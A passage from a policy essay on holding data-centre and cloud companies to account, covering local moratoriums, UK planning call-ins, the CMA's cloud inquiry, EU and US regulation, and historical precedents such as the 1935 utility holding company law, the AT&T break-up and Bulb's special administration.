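A moratorium stops new approvals for a period, or until some condition is met. More than 500 American jurisdictions had adopted a moratorium or a ban before November, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national halt in Congress in March 2026, and Sanders repeated the call after the November votes. Virginia's legislators considered a pause in 2026 but did not adopt one. In Britain, the Green Party has called for a halt in England, and campaigners have asked for one in Scotland.

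The best argument for a moratorium is that data centres should have the consent of the people who live near them. They put up with the noise, the traffic and the altered landscape, while the benefits go to users and shareholders far away. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes how Black-led groups in Memphis who opposed xAI's site wanted a say in whether polluting plants come to their neighbourhoods at all. A pause also helps towns negotiate better terms. A small town that has never seen a data-centre contract has to negotiate noise, water, tax and demolition with one of the richest companies in the world, usually on the company's timetable. A pause of 180 days, the length of some recent ones, gives it time to write its rules before the next application arrives.

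The other side has three serious replies. The first is that the investment may go elsewhere. Gradient Flow expects developers refused in one state to try Texas, Tennessee, the Dakotas or another country, possibly somewhere with weaker environmental rules and less public oversight. The state that refused them would lose the tax revenue and construction jobs.

Second, a country that doesn't build data centres may come to depend on computing abroad. Hospitals and universities in Scotland would still need processing capacity after a moratorium, and some of it would be subject to another government's laws. This is a real drawback, but people often overstate it. If Amazon or Microsoft owns the Scottish data centre, Scotland still depends on an American company, and gains mainly the power to inspect and regulate the building.

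The third reply is that a town's refusal raises costs for other people. With fewer sites, computing stays scarce, and banks and large technology firms can outbid start-ups for it. The town may not avoid higher electricity costs either. Ohio and Virginia are both in PJM's region, so if a company turned away in Ohio builds in Virginia, customers in the Ohio town still pay the higher auction price.

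The main factual question is whether a moratorium reduces building or only moves it, and nobody has measured this well. A moratorium is most likely to move building elsewhere when one town acts alone, and a national halt would be harder to avoid without leaving the country. A short pause with an end date and a list of rules to write keeps most of the benefit of local consent and risks little investment. An indefinite ban needs a stronger justification, and a pause of any length needs someone to check that it is being followed. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that after Texas's governor announced the state would stop issuing permits, the advocacy group Public Citizen found that some were still being issued.

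Janine Yorio, chief executive of Community Digital Technologies, told MeriTalk that a moratorium wouldn't solve the underlying problem and that people who live near data centres should own part of them. Part-ownership would give residents an income, though a small stake would carry few votes.

### When ministers take over the decision

An English council has less power than most American ones to make a refusal final. It normally has 13 weeks to decide a large application, or 16 if the project needs an environmental assessment. If it refuses, the developer has six months to appeal to the Planning Inspectorate, a national agency whose inspectors can grant permission themselves. Neighbours cannot appeal an approval, but they have six weeks to ask a court to rule it unlawful.

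Ministers can also take the decision away from the council. The housing secretary can "call in" an application before the council decides it, or take over an appeal from the inspector. In 2025 Angela Rayner, then housing secretary, overruled Buckinghamshire Council and approved a large data centre on a former landfill site at Iver. Campaigners challenged the approval in court over the data centre's climate effects, and in early 2026 the government conceded that the permission should not stand. Since January 2026 developers have also been able to ask for a data centre to go through the system for nationally significant projects, in which a minister decides and the council only submits evidence.

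English councils cannot copy the votes in Ohio, either. They have to judge each application on its merits, so a blanket moratorium by a Green-run council would probably fail in court. Residents cannot force a binding referendum on an application. A halt in England would have to come from national government. Planning is devolved in Scotland, where ministers could restrict data centres through national planning policy and can already call in applications.

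Central control can be democratic. Ministers answer to Parliament and voters can remove them, whereas a council answers only to people in its own area, who may refuse something the rest of the country needs. But voters weigh many issues in a national election, and the people of Iver are a tiny fraction of the electorate. If a minister overrules them, she should at least publish the site's expected power use and emissions and the conditions the council asked for.

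### What a veto reaches

A town that refuses a data centre controls only how that site is used. The company still sets its prices, decides who gets scarce chips and can cut off customers, including the town's own hospital. A refusal can also strengthen companies that built earlier. According to National Law Review, existing data centres are likely to face less new competition, and perhaps charge higher rents, as local limits spread. That favours a hyperscaler with a campus in the next county over a newcomer that might have undercut it.

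The town's power also shrinks as the project advances. Before the first vote, it can refuse for almost any lawful reason. After construction, it can fine the operator for breaking a noise limit, but it usually can't close the site, and a later ban normally doesn't apply to existing buildings. So the council has to get what it wants in writing at the start. The conditions should bind later operators, require yearly figures for the site's own power and water use, and require a new application and public hearing for each expansion.

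## Which regulators can call cloud companies to account

Competition authorities in Britain and the European Union have spent years examining what cloud companies charge their customers and how hard they make it for them to leave, neither of which a town council can decide. More recently, financial regulators have started to ask what would happen to banks if a cloud company failed. Each of these bodies is a forum in Bovens's sense, but some can do little more than collect information, and others can impose large fines but have never fined a cloud company.

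### Why customers stay

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began looking into the cloud market in 2022, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took over its concerns the next year, according to Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments to address cloud market*. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) concluded that competition was not working well in the market, where customers spent £10.5 billion in 2024. It found that less than 1% of customers change supplier each year. If 1% changed each year, about 90% would still be with their first supplier after ten years.

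Customers may stay because they are satisfied, and many told the CMA that they valued the quality and innovation they got. The prices of some services had also fallen. But many customers also said that moving would cost more than it was worth. Amazon and Microsoft had for years earned returns substantially above their cost of capital, the return investors require to put money in. If customers moved easily, competition would normally eliminate those extra returns.

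One obstacle to switching providers is the egress fee, which cloud companies charge for taking data out. Suppose a cloud company charges 8 cents a gigabyte, and a hospital and an online shop each spend $20,000 a month with it. Moving the hospital's 500 terabytes of scans elsewhere would cost $40,000, or two months' spending. Moving the shop's 5 terabytes would cost $400. The CMA found that the fees most affect smaller customers and those that store a lot of data.

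Technical barriers may make it just as hard for the shop to switch suppliers, and lower fees would not remove them. If its stock system uses a database service that only Amazon offers, its programmers have to rewrite and test the software before it will run anywhere else, and its staff may not know the new supplier's tools.

The third obstacle applies to Microsoft alone. Many organisations run Microsoft programs such as Windows Server and SQL Server, a database product, on rented computers. The CMA found that Amazon and Google sometimes pay Microsoft more for this software than Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers. For example, if Microsoft charges its customers £100 for the software and £200 for the computing, they pay £300. If Amazon has to pay Microsoft £120 for the same software, it must charge £320 or sell its computing at £180 to match Microsoft's total. Customers who already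 own licences for the software usually can't use them on Amazon's or Google's cloud.

The CMA did not accept every complaint. It found that discounts for customers who promise to spend a certain amount did not harm competition, because rivals could profitably match them. It reached a similar view, for now, on the free credits that cloud companies give to new customers. It also found that rented AI chips had little effect on the wider market, since few customers used them and most of those were AI developers. The inquiry therefore does little to settle who gets scarce chips.

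The CMA gave £500 million a year as an illustration of how much extra British customers would pay if prices were 5% too high. It did not estimate that prices were 5% too high, although people often quote the figure as what customers overpay.

Microsoft and Amazon both rejected the CMA's findings, according to City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance*. Microsoft objected that the recommendations left out Google, and Amazon said intervention was unwarranted.

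### Promises in place of a formal case

The CMA group that ran the inquiry recommended investigating Amazon and Microsoft for strategic market status, under a law that took effect in 2025. If the CMA gives a firm this status, it can set binding rules for the firm's conduct and fine the firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them.

In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to open cloud investigations for the time being. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), it had got Microsoft and Amazon to make changes voluntarily. Departing customers previously had 60 days to move their data out of Microsoft's cloud without a fee, and 90 days to move it out of Amazon's. Both companies extended this to 180 days and included customers who move only one service. They also agreed to lower their fees for moving data between clouds that a customer uses at the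 same time, and to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

The board's main reason was speed. A strategic market status investigation normally takes up to nine months, and the CMA then has to consult on each rule. The voluntary fee changes started almost immediately. The board also cited the government's instruction to use the regime to support growth. The board's chair, Doug Gurr, used to run Amazon's British business and properly took no part, but this left a deputy to lead its most important decision on the cloud.

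The arrangement's weakness is that the CMA cannot fine a company for breaking a promise. It can only open the investigation it put off. The companies did agree to write the new fee terms into their British contracts, so customers can enforce them. A large bank might sue Microsoft over a transfer fee, but a small charity probably won't.

In October the CMA reported that both companies had made meaningful improvements, starting with direct connections to Google. It also said more was needed, particularly on the systems that control who can log in and what they can do, which work differently on each cloud. It is keeping a formal investigation under review and will report again in spring 2027.

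The companies have dates and numbers for their changes, which is more than Rosenbacke and colleagues would get from most organisations. But how many customers leave matters more. Amazon and Microsoft agreed to give the CMA figures on how many customers use the new terms. A member of Parliament could ask the CMA to publish the totals, along with an updated switching rate. If that rate is still below 1% after a full year of free transfers, then fees were not the main thing stopping customers from switching.

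### Microsoft's software

The CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, and in May 2026 it opened a strategic market status investigation into the company's business software. On 16 October it proposed giving Microsoft that status. More than a million British organisations use the software, which includes Windows, Word, Teams and the Copilot assistant. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final decision.

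*Windows Of Opportunity* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Macfarlanes, sets out Microsoft's defence. Microsoft argued that the CMA had wrongly combined five separate kinds of product, with different customers and competitors, into one. It also argued that customers can already mix its products with other companies', and that Copilot is a distinct layer of AI that the CMA should leave out. The CMA provisionally rejected these arguments. It replied that the grouping reflects how Microsoft sells the products and how customers use them, and found that more than twice as many British organisations use Microsoft's main Copilot product as any alternative.

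If the CMA decides against Microsoft, it may require the company to charge fair and equal prices for its software whichever cloud a customer runs it on, and to change its rules on moving existing licences. Equal prices would remove the £20 gap in the example above. These requirements would apply only to Microsoft, so Amazon and Google would benefit along with customers, and Amazon's customers would find it no easier to leave Amazon.

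The CMA published the responses to its proposal on 2 December, and at least eight of them are anonymous. The senders may have had various reasons for withholding their names, but customers and partners who depend on Microsoft have reason to avoid criticising it publicly.

### Keeping the banks running

In July 2026 the Treasury brought four cloud companies under the direct supervision of Britain's financial regulators for the first time. The companies are the local or European arms of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Bank of England and two other regulators oversee them jointly, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's notice *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). A "critical third party" is a supplier whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once.

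The regulators can demand information, assess how well a supplier would cope with a failure, and make and enforce rules. The designated companies must follow six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. The law also lets the regulators censure a supplier publicly or restrict its sales to financial firms. Restricting Amazon's sales would be hard, because suddenly cutting British banks off from its cloud would cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

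The UK's critical third parties (CTP) regime came into force on 1 January 2025, but the Treasury did not make the first designations until 18 months later, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026). No company was under the regime's supervision during the failures at Amazon and Microsoft in October 2025.

Bank customers should benefit from this oversight, but it covers only the resilience of services to financial firms, not market power. If a cloud company raised its prices to banks by 40% and gave its own AI products the best chips, it would not have to answer to these regulators as long as its service never failed. They also have no authority over the same company's service to a hospital.

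The two aims overlap in one place, because a bank that can move its systems quickly is both safer if its supplier fails and harder to overcharge. A financial regulator that tests whether a bank could leave its supplier would therefore produce evidence the CMA could use.

HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* includes statements from all four companies welcoming the regime or promising to comply with it. They have been much less friendly to competition rules. They may simply think that resilience rules are sensible, but these rules also do not limit their prices or their hold on customers.

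The EU's equivalent is the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. European authorities have designated 19 suppliers under it, according to Katten's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. The authorities can inspect a supplier's premises and recommend changes. If a supplier withholds information, they can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. These penalties don't apply to a supplier that ignores the recommendations, but national regulators can order banks to stop using it as a last resort.

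### Three European laws on the cloud

**The Digital Markets Act** puts duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need to reach their customers. These duties include limits on favouring their own products and a ban on disproportionate conditions for ending a contract. A company normally becomes a gatekeeper by passing thresholds such as 45 million monthly users in the EU. Cloud users are hard to count, because a bank with one cloud contract may use it to serve ten million people. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations to decide whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be treated as gatekeepers even if they don't meet the thresholds.

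On 25 June 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Amazon and Microsoft should be designated as gatekeepers for cloud services under the Digital Markets Act. *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites their entrenched customers, high switching costs and partnerships with AI companies. The Commission thought that the two companies were keeping much of the new demand from AI inside their own systems. In this it went further than the UK's Competition and Markets Authority had a year earlier.

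The final decision was still pending at the end of November. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*, citing two unnamed sources, reported that the Commission was set to confirm its view within weeks and would add new conditions for cloud services. The companies would then have six months to comply, so the duties can't take effect before the middle of 2027.

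Amazon replied that competition in Europe is healthy and that the EU's rules overlap. Microsoft complained that regulators were ignoring Google's growing power. The Open Markets Institute, a campaign group that usually opposes both companies, partly agrees with Microsoft. Its *Levelling the playing field for cloud services* asks the Commission to investigate Google's cloud too, and to rewrite the gatekeeper duties to fit the cloud. According to Slaughter and May's *Digital Markets Act*, a third Commission inquiry is examining whether the current duties fit, and it may lead to changes.

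**The Data Act** is less well known, but most of it has applied since September 2025, and it covers cloud sellers of every size without regulators having to designate them first. A customer who wants to switch has to give no more than two months' notice and then normally has a right to complete the move within 30 days. The seller can extend this to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically impossible. From 12 January 2027 sellers may not charge for switching, though they can still recover their costs when a customer uses two clouds side by side.

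Amazon relies on this law when it says that the EU already regulates how clouds work together, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. It has a point about fees, since under the Data Act the hospital in the earlier example would pay nothing to move its 500 terabytes. But the shop would still have to rewrite its software, because the law requires sellers of specialised services to provide open interfaces and usable copies of the data, but not to make the service work the same elsewhere. Each member state appoints its own enforcers and sets its own penalties, so customers' protection may depend on where they are.

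**The Cloud and AI Development Act** is still a proposal, published by the Commission on 3 June 2026. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) explains that it would create four levels of assurance for cloud services that public bodies buy. At the higher levels, an assessment would cover who controls the seller, its subcontractors and the development of its software. This would address the danger that a foreign company or its government could cut off a European ministry. Reinier van Lanschot, one of the two members of the European Parliament leading work on the proposal, warned that critical systems run on other people's technology and "someone else can switch it off", according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026).

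On 11 November he and his colleague Diego Solier presented a draft report, which is not yet the Parliament's position. They want common European standards, applied by accredited auditors, so that sellers can't look for the label that is easiest to get. They would also require private firms in critical sectors such as energy and health to assess which of their activities need the higher levels, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*.

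Opponents, mostly from outside the EU, regard the proposal as discriminatory, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). They also say it would be expensive. The European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank, estimates the cost at €115 billion between 2027 and 2036, according to *Η Ευρώπη θέλει τεχνολογική απεξάρτηση, οι αμερικανικοί κολοσσοί προειδοποιούν* (2026) from InfoCom, a Greek technology site. A trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta paid for the study. The estimate ranges from €35.6 billion if governments apply the strict levels narrowly to €233 billion if they apply them widely. The study doesn't estimate the value of better security or independence, so it can't show whether the law would be worth having.

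About €79 billion of the €115 billion is the cost of moving applications and rewriting software. This figure overstates normal switching costs, because moving to a service that meets the strictest European levels is harder than an ordinary change of supplier. Still, if the industry cites these costs while telling competition authorities that customers can leave, officials should ask it to reconcile the two claims.

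The proposal would give public bodies a better choice of supplier but no forum for holding suppliers to account. A European company that passed every assessment could still overcharge a city council. The proposal also aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, partly by simplifying permits, which could reduce local communities' power to refuse a site.

### The United States has no cloud regulator

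No American agency is responsible for supervising cloud companies' prices, contract terms or treatment of customers, but several have authority over some of these matters. The Federal Trade Commission can compel companies to produce documents, as it did for its report on cloud companies and AI laboratories. News organisations reported in November 2024 that the commission had opened an investigation of Microsoft that included cloud licensing. Such investigations are confidential, so customers usually don't learn what the commission asked.

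The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can also sue under competition law, but these cases are slow. The Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020, and the judge ruled that the company had broken the law almost four years later. A 1962 law lets federal bank regulators examine companies that provide services to banks. Like the British financial regulators, they look at the safety of the banks, and they seldom publish what they find.

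The table compares the main regimes on the three things Bovens's definition requires of a forum. A dagger (†) marks a power with no reported use against a cloud company by early December 2026.

| Regime | Information it can get | Whom it can question | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK strategic market status | Internal documents and data, by order | The company, its rivals and customers | Binding conduct rules†; fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover† |
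| UK critical third parties | How services to financial firms would survive a failure | The four designated suppliers | Resilience rules in force; public censure†; limits on sales to financial firms† |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | The same, including by inspection | The 19 designated suppliers | Recommendations; daily penalties for withholding information†; orders to banks to stop using a supplier† |
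| EU Digital Markets Act | Internal documents and data, by order | The company, its rivals and customers | Gatekeeper duties†; fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches† |
| EU Data Act | Depends on the national authority | Any cloud seller with customers in the EU | Switching rights in force; national penalties† |
| EU Cloud and AI Development Act (proposed) | Who controls a seller and its software | Sellers seeking public contracts | Exclusion from some contracts† |
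| US Federal Trade Commission | Internal documents, by order | Any company under investigation | A published report; court cases and orders† |

The investigations have had some effect. Amazon and Microsoft changed their British fees while the CMA was deciding whether to open a case, so an unused power can still influence companies that expect a regulator to use it. But Rosenbacke and colleagues are right to be suspicious of untried powers. More than four years after Ofcom started asking questions, British competition law still imposes no binding rule specific to either company's cloud business.

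No regulator in the table has a clear duty to ask how a cloud company divides scarce AI chips among its customers and its own divisions. Outside finance, no regulator routinely reviews decisions to cut off a customer, such as Microsoft's decision to cut off the Israeli military unit.

### Rules borrowed from railways and telephones

The best-known American proposals for filling these gaps come from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre at Vanderbilt University. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that lawmakers should treat the cloud as they once treated railways, telephones and electricity. They favour forced separation of businesses, along with rules on equal treatment and making services work together. Such rules usually come with transparency about prices and terms, because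 customers can't detect unequal treatment without knowing what others pay.

In the 1870s, American railways gave secret rebates to big shippers such as Standard Oil, which used them to undercut smaller rivals. In 1887 Congress required railways to publish their rates and banned unreasonable preferences. A similar rule for cloud companies would stop them from giving a laboratory they partly own better terms than a comparable outsider. They could still offer discounts for large orders or long contracts, as long as any customer who met the conditions could get them.

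The rule is harder to write when capacity is short. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 chips free and five customers each want 4,000. The company could give each customer 2,000, as a utility might ration water, but an AI developer that needs 4,000 connected chips to train its model may have no use for 2,000. Serving the first two to ask, or the two highest bidders, would make better use of the chips but leave three customers with none. A regulator could accept any of these methods, but it should require the company to choose one in advance, publish it and apply it to its own divisions as well.

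Interoperability means that a customer can combine services from different companies, or move between them, without rebuilding its systems. The Data Act and the British promises already go some way towards it. The nearest American precedent involves toll-free 800 numbers. Until 1993, a company that changed supplier lost its 800 number, which it might have printed on millions of catalogues. Regulators then made the numbers portable. The economist Brian Viard, in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?* (2007), found that AT&T and MCI cut their profit margins in response.

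The toll-free market was growing fast before 1993, but his result shows that companies still gained more from charging locked-in customers high prices than from attracting new customers with low ones. This is evidence against a common defence of the cloud companies, that they have to keep prices low to attract new customers in a fast-growing market. A portability rule would probably do less for cloud customers, however, because a database is much harder to move than a telephone number.

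Publishing the prices that customers pay can push prices up. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping that buyers would shop around. Prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. The economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard, in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997), concluded that the figures had probably helped the few sellers avoid undercutting each other. The cloud also has few large sellers, so it would be safer to publish standard prices and the conditions for discounts, and to let only a regulator see what each customer pays.

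### Would such rules slow investment?

Cloud companies and their defenders say that utility rules would discourage investment and freeze a market that is still changing. Manne and colleagues objected to judging cloud profits by a fixed standard partly for this reason. A company that must share each new feature with its rivals has less reason to develop it. Rules also go out of date quickly. A regulator who set technical standards for the cloud in 2015 would have written them for ordinary servers, and might have made it harder to introduce the huge linked groups of AI chips that laboratories now rent. Large companies can also afford lawyers to handle complicated rules more easily than new competitors can.

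These are good reasons to be wary of some of the rules. Price control is the riskiest, because a regulator would need to know what AI computing ought to cost in a market where chips improve every year. If it based prices on invested capital, as utility commissions do, it might encourage companies to build too much, which Averch and Johnson's theory predicts. A detailed technical standard also risks freezing the market.

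The objection is much weaker against rules that make it easier for customers to switch providers. A ban on exit fees takes away revenue from customers who have already decided to leave, and gives rivals a better reason to build. Amazon and Microsoft kept increasing their investment as the Data Act took effect, which doesn't suggest that its switching rules did much harm. This is weak evidence, though, because demand for AI would have driven their spending anyway.

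Equal treatment falls in between. A cloud company may invest in a laboratory partly because it expects to give that laboratory priority, and the laboratory may then get its chips sooner. Banning any preference could therefore reduce such investment. A legislator who is unsure could begin by requiring cloud companies to report chip prices and delivery times to a regulator, and ban preferences only if the reports showed that partly owned laboratories consistently got better terms.

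Legislators can also limit the damage from a bad rule by giving it an end date. In Britain, strategic market status lapses after five years unless the CMA makes its case again. Legislators can specify a result, such as a customer being able to move a standard database within 30 days, and leave the engineering to the companies. They could also exempt small sellers below a set size, so that newcomers don't need compliance staff before they have customers.

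## Taking control away by law

Competition rules can limit what a cloud company does, but they leave the same owners in charge. Benn's fifth question was about removing the people in charge. Governments have several ways to do this to an infrastructure company. From mildest to harshest, they can:

1. attach conditions to a licence
2. refuse the licence or withdraw it
3. appoint an administrator to run the company for a time in place of its owners
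4. force the owners to sell part of the company, or ban one company from owning two linked businesses, which lawyers call structural separation.

### Losing a licence

In Britain a company needs a licence from Ofgem, the energy regulator, to sell electricity to households. When a supplier fails, Ofgem withdraws its licence and picks another supplier to take over its customers. After gas prices soared in 2021, Ofgem moved more than two million households this way without interrupting their power. The method works because electricity is the same whoever sells it, and other companies own the wires. Cloud computing customers could not all be moved this quickly, since a hospital's records system built on Amazon's software, for example, would not run on Google's the next morning.

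Neither Britain nor the United States requires a general licence to sell cloud services. In October 2021 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American phone companies, revoked the authority of China Telecom's US subsidiary to provide phone service because it feared the Chinese government could use the company for spying. The subsidiary had 60 days to stop providing phone service, but in 2024 it was still selling cloud services in the United States.

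China licenses cloud companies and generally refuses foreign ones, so two Chinese firms, Sinnet and NWCD, operate Amazon's cloud there. Sinnet bought the equipment in the Beijing region in 2017. Customers in China have accounts separate from the rest of Amazon's cloud, and new services often reach them late. A state can therefore put another company in charge of a cloud company's data centres without stopping the service. But Amazon accepted the terms as a condition of entering the market, and China wanted state control rather than accountability to customers.

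For an established company, a licence condition is most useful as a way to prepare for a handover. Regulators require the largest banks to write plans, called living wills, for winding the bank up without a public bailout. A legislature could license the biggest cloud providers on condition that they write and test similar plans for handing over their services.

A data centre needs permits, but taking them away can be expensive. An English council can order a lawful existing use of land to stop if a minister confirms the order, but it must then compensate the owner. Few councils could afford to compensate a hyperscaler.

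### How Congress broke up the power companies

The closest precedent for taking control from companies like these is a 1935 American law. By the early 1930s, three groups controlled about 47% of the electricity from investor-owned companies, according to EBSCO's *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 (PUHCA)*. They used holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies. Some groups had up to ten layers of companies between the top company and the local utility.

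Layers of holding companies let a small investment control a great deal of property. Suppose a utility has $100 million of plants and lines, with half the money from lenders, a quarter from preferred shares without votes, and a quarter from ordinary shares. Half of the ordinary shares, worth $12.5 million, is enough for control. If a holding company buys that block and raises its own money in the same proportions, control of the holding company costs an eighth as much, or about $1.6 million. A second holding company on top of the first divides the cost by eight again, to about $195,000. Meta's ten-vote shares also let investors control more than they paid for, but to a far smaller degree.

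The holding companies also charged their own utilities for engineering, management and loans, and the utilities put those charges on customers' bills. A state commission could see the charge but often had no power over a parent company in another state. Heavy borrowing at every layer made the groups fragile. Samuel Insull's Chicago-based group collapsed in 1932 and ruined many small investors.

President Franklin Roosevelt wanted holding companies abolished, and the industry called the proposal a "death sentence". More than 14,000 telegrams protesting it reached Congress. Senator Hugo Black subpoenaed the telegraph records and proved that the telegrams had come from only eleven locations, according to the encyclopedia article *Public Utilities Holding Company Act*. Lobbyists had paid for nearly all of them and signed them with the names of people who knew nothing about it. The scandal helped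 a compromise pass in August 1935.

Section 1 of U.S. Congress' *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* (1935) describes the companies as "affected with a national public interest", a phrase close to the one Chief Justice Waite had used about Chicago's grain warehouses. Any company with 10% of a utility's votes counted as a holding company, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump*. It had to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal financial regulator. Section 11 then required three changes:

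- **One connected system.** Each group could keep one system of utilities that worked together in one area. It could keep another only if that system could not stand alone without losing substantial economies, was in the same state or a neighbouring one, and was not too big for effective local management or regulation.
- **Related businesses only.** The group had to give up anything that was not reasonably incidental to its utilities.
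- **A simpler structure.** No more than two layers of holding companies could remain above a utility, and the votes had to be distributed fairly among investors.

A company had a year to comply with an order, and the SEC could extend the deadline by another year. If the company did not comply, a court could take possession of its property and appoint a trustee. Companies could also propose their own plans, which the SEC and a court had to find fair to investors.

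The industry announced a court challenge seventeen days after the Act passed, according to the SEC Historical Society. Many companies refused to register, so the SEC sued one of the largest, Electric Bond and Share. The company wanted the Supreme Court to strike down the whole Act, but in 1938 the Court ruled only on the registration rules and upheld them. Time magazine wrote a few years later that the government had chosen "a harmless clause" for its first court fight. The SEC also delayed the separations, and did not ask for plans until about 1940.

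The decisive case, in 1946, involved the North American Company, which controlled about 80 companies in 17 states and the District of Columbia. The SEC had ordered it to keep only its system around St Louis. North American argued that Congress could not regulate share ownership and that the order took its property without compensation. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It noted that the company could distribute its holdings to its own shareholders, who would then own the same businesses directly, rather than dump them on the market for cash. Later that year the Court also upheld the requirement that groups simplify their structures.

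According to the SEC's annual reports, 2,419 companies had come under the Act by 1962. They included 216 holding companies and about a thousand utilities, but also laundries, cinemas and a baseball club. The groups had divested more than 900 companies, with assets of about $13 billion, and fewer than twenty registered groups remained.

The SEC, which administered the Public Utility Holding Company Act, concluded in the 1980s that the law had "outlived its purpose" and recommended repeal, according to *PUHCA's Gone* (2006), a law-journal article. Congress repealed it in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* explains. Congress gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission limited powers instead, chiefly to inspect holding companies' books. Under the old law, a hyperscaler that bought 10% of a utility's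 voting shares would have had to register or win an exemption, and might have had to choose between the utility and its other businesses. Most states still review the sale of a utility.

### Why it worked

Congress set the principle for the whole industry, so the SEC did not have to prove that North American had done anything wrong. Companies had to register first, which gave officials the facts they needed to judge each group. Companies mostly planned their own breakups, and shareholders exchanged one set of shares for another, so the government did not have to find a buyer or fund a purchase.

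It also helped that each local utility already had its own plants, staff and customers, so it could keep supplying power whoever owned its shares. Using the 1935 method on cloud companies would take more preparation, because much of their value is in software shared by all their data centres.

### Why courts now refuse

The Justice Department sued AT&T in November 1974. AT&T owned the main long-distance telephone network, most local phone companies and the factories that made their equipment, and its long-distance rivals could reach customers only through its local lines. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its 22 local companies, which became seven independent regional companies on 1 January 1984. AT&T's shareholders received one share in each of the seven for every ten AT&T shares they held. A judge supervised the arrangement until 1996. Four of the seven later became part of the company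 now called AT&T, so a separation may not last unless merger law stops the companies from recombining.

Judges have been more cautious with Google. In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta refused in September 2025 to make the company sell its Chrome browser. He held that a more drastic remedy requires stronger proof that illegal conduct produced the monopoly, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). He thought the proof too weak for a sale. Instead, Google has to share some data with qualifying competitors, which can include some AI companies, and supply them with search results for five years. Google is appealing. The government wants the appeal court to stop Google paying to be the default search engine, but it has not appealed the ruling on Chrome.

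The other case concerned the software that auctions advertising space on websites. On 2 September 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to make Google sell its ad exchange (Axios, *Google won't be forced to break up its ads business*, 2026). During the trial she worried that no credible buyer existed and that Google's appeals would delay a sale for years, according to Digiday. The U.S. Department of Justice had warned that conduct rules would turn the judge and the government into "ad tech bureaucrats". That warning looks fair so far, because in October the two sides still disagreed about who should nominate the monitor and whether Google should have six months or twelve to connect its exchange to a rival system, according to AdExchanger's *Google And The DOJ Filed Their Proposed Final Judgments*.

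American competition authorities have now failed in all three recent attempts to break up a large technology company, including the Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta, as Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* points out. But a government can sometimes force a sale without winning such a case. In 2009 Britain's Competition Commission, a forerunner of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), ordered the airport operator BAA to sell Gatwick, Stansted and one Scottish airport after a market investigation, without finding that BAA had broken any law. BAA fought the order in court and sold the last of the three in 2013. The CMA's cloud inquiry was the same kind of investigation, so the CMA had the power to order a sale, but it made recommendations instead.

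In April 2024 Congress ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of TikTok, the video app, or lose access to US app stores. The Supreme Court upheld the law the following January. President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement, and in January 2026 a joint venture took over the business, with ByteDance keeping just under 20%. Oracle was one of the main investors, so the law took control from one powerful company and gave a hyperscaler a larger role.

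### Removing the owners without stopping the service

Temporary administrators are much quicker than a break-up, and three European cases suggest when they work.

The British energy supplier Bulb had about 1.6 million customers when it collapsed in November 2021, too many for Ofgem to move to a rival in the usual way. The government instead used special administration, a procedure for cases where a transfer is impractical, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023). An administrator kept the company running on public money until its rival Octopus took over the customers.

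The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's forecaster, put the cost of the Bulb bailout at £6.5 billion in November 2022, according to The Independent's *Cost of Bulb bailout rises to £6.5bn*. By January 2023 the National Audit Office estimated £3.02 billion, or about £1,900 for each customer. Gas prices then fell, and Octopus had to repay most of the money under its deal. The administrators eventually forecast that the government would recover all but £6 million, according to City AM's *Octopus to repay £3bn of Bulb nationalisation costs after supplier's collapse*. Any shortfall could be added to energy bills.

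Customers kept their supply at a small final cost, but the public carried a very large risk in the meantime. The case is good evidence that an administrator can keep a service going. But Bulb's owners had little left to defend, so it is weak evidence that a government could take a profitable company from unwilling owners.

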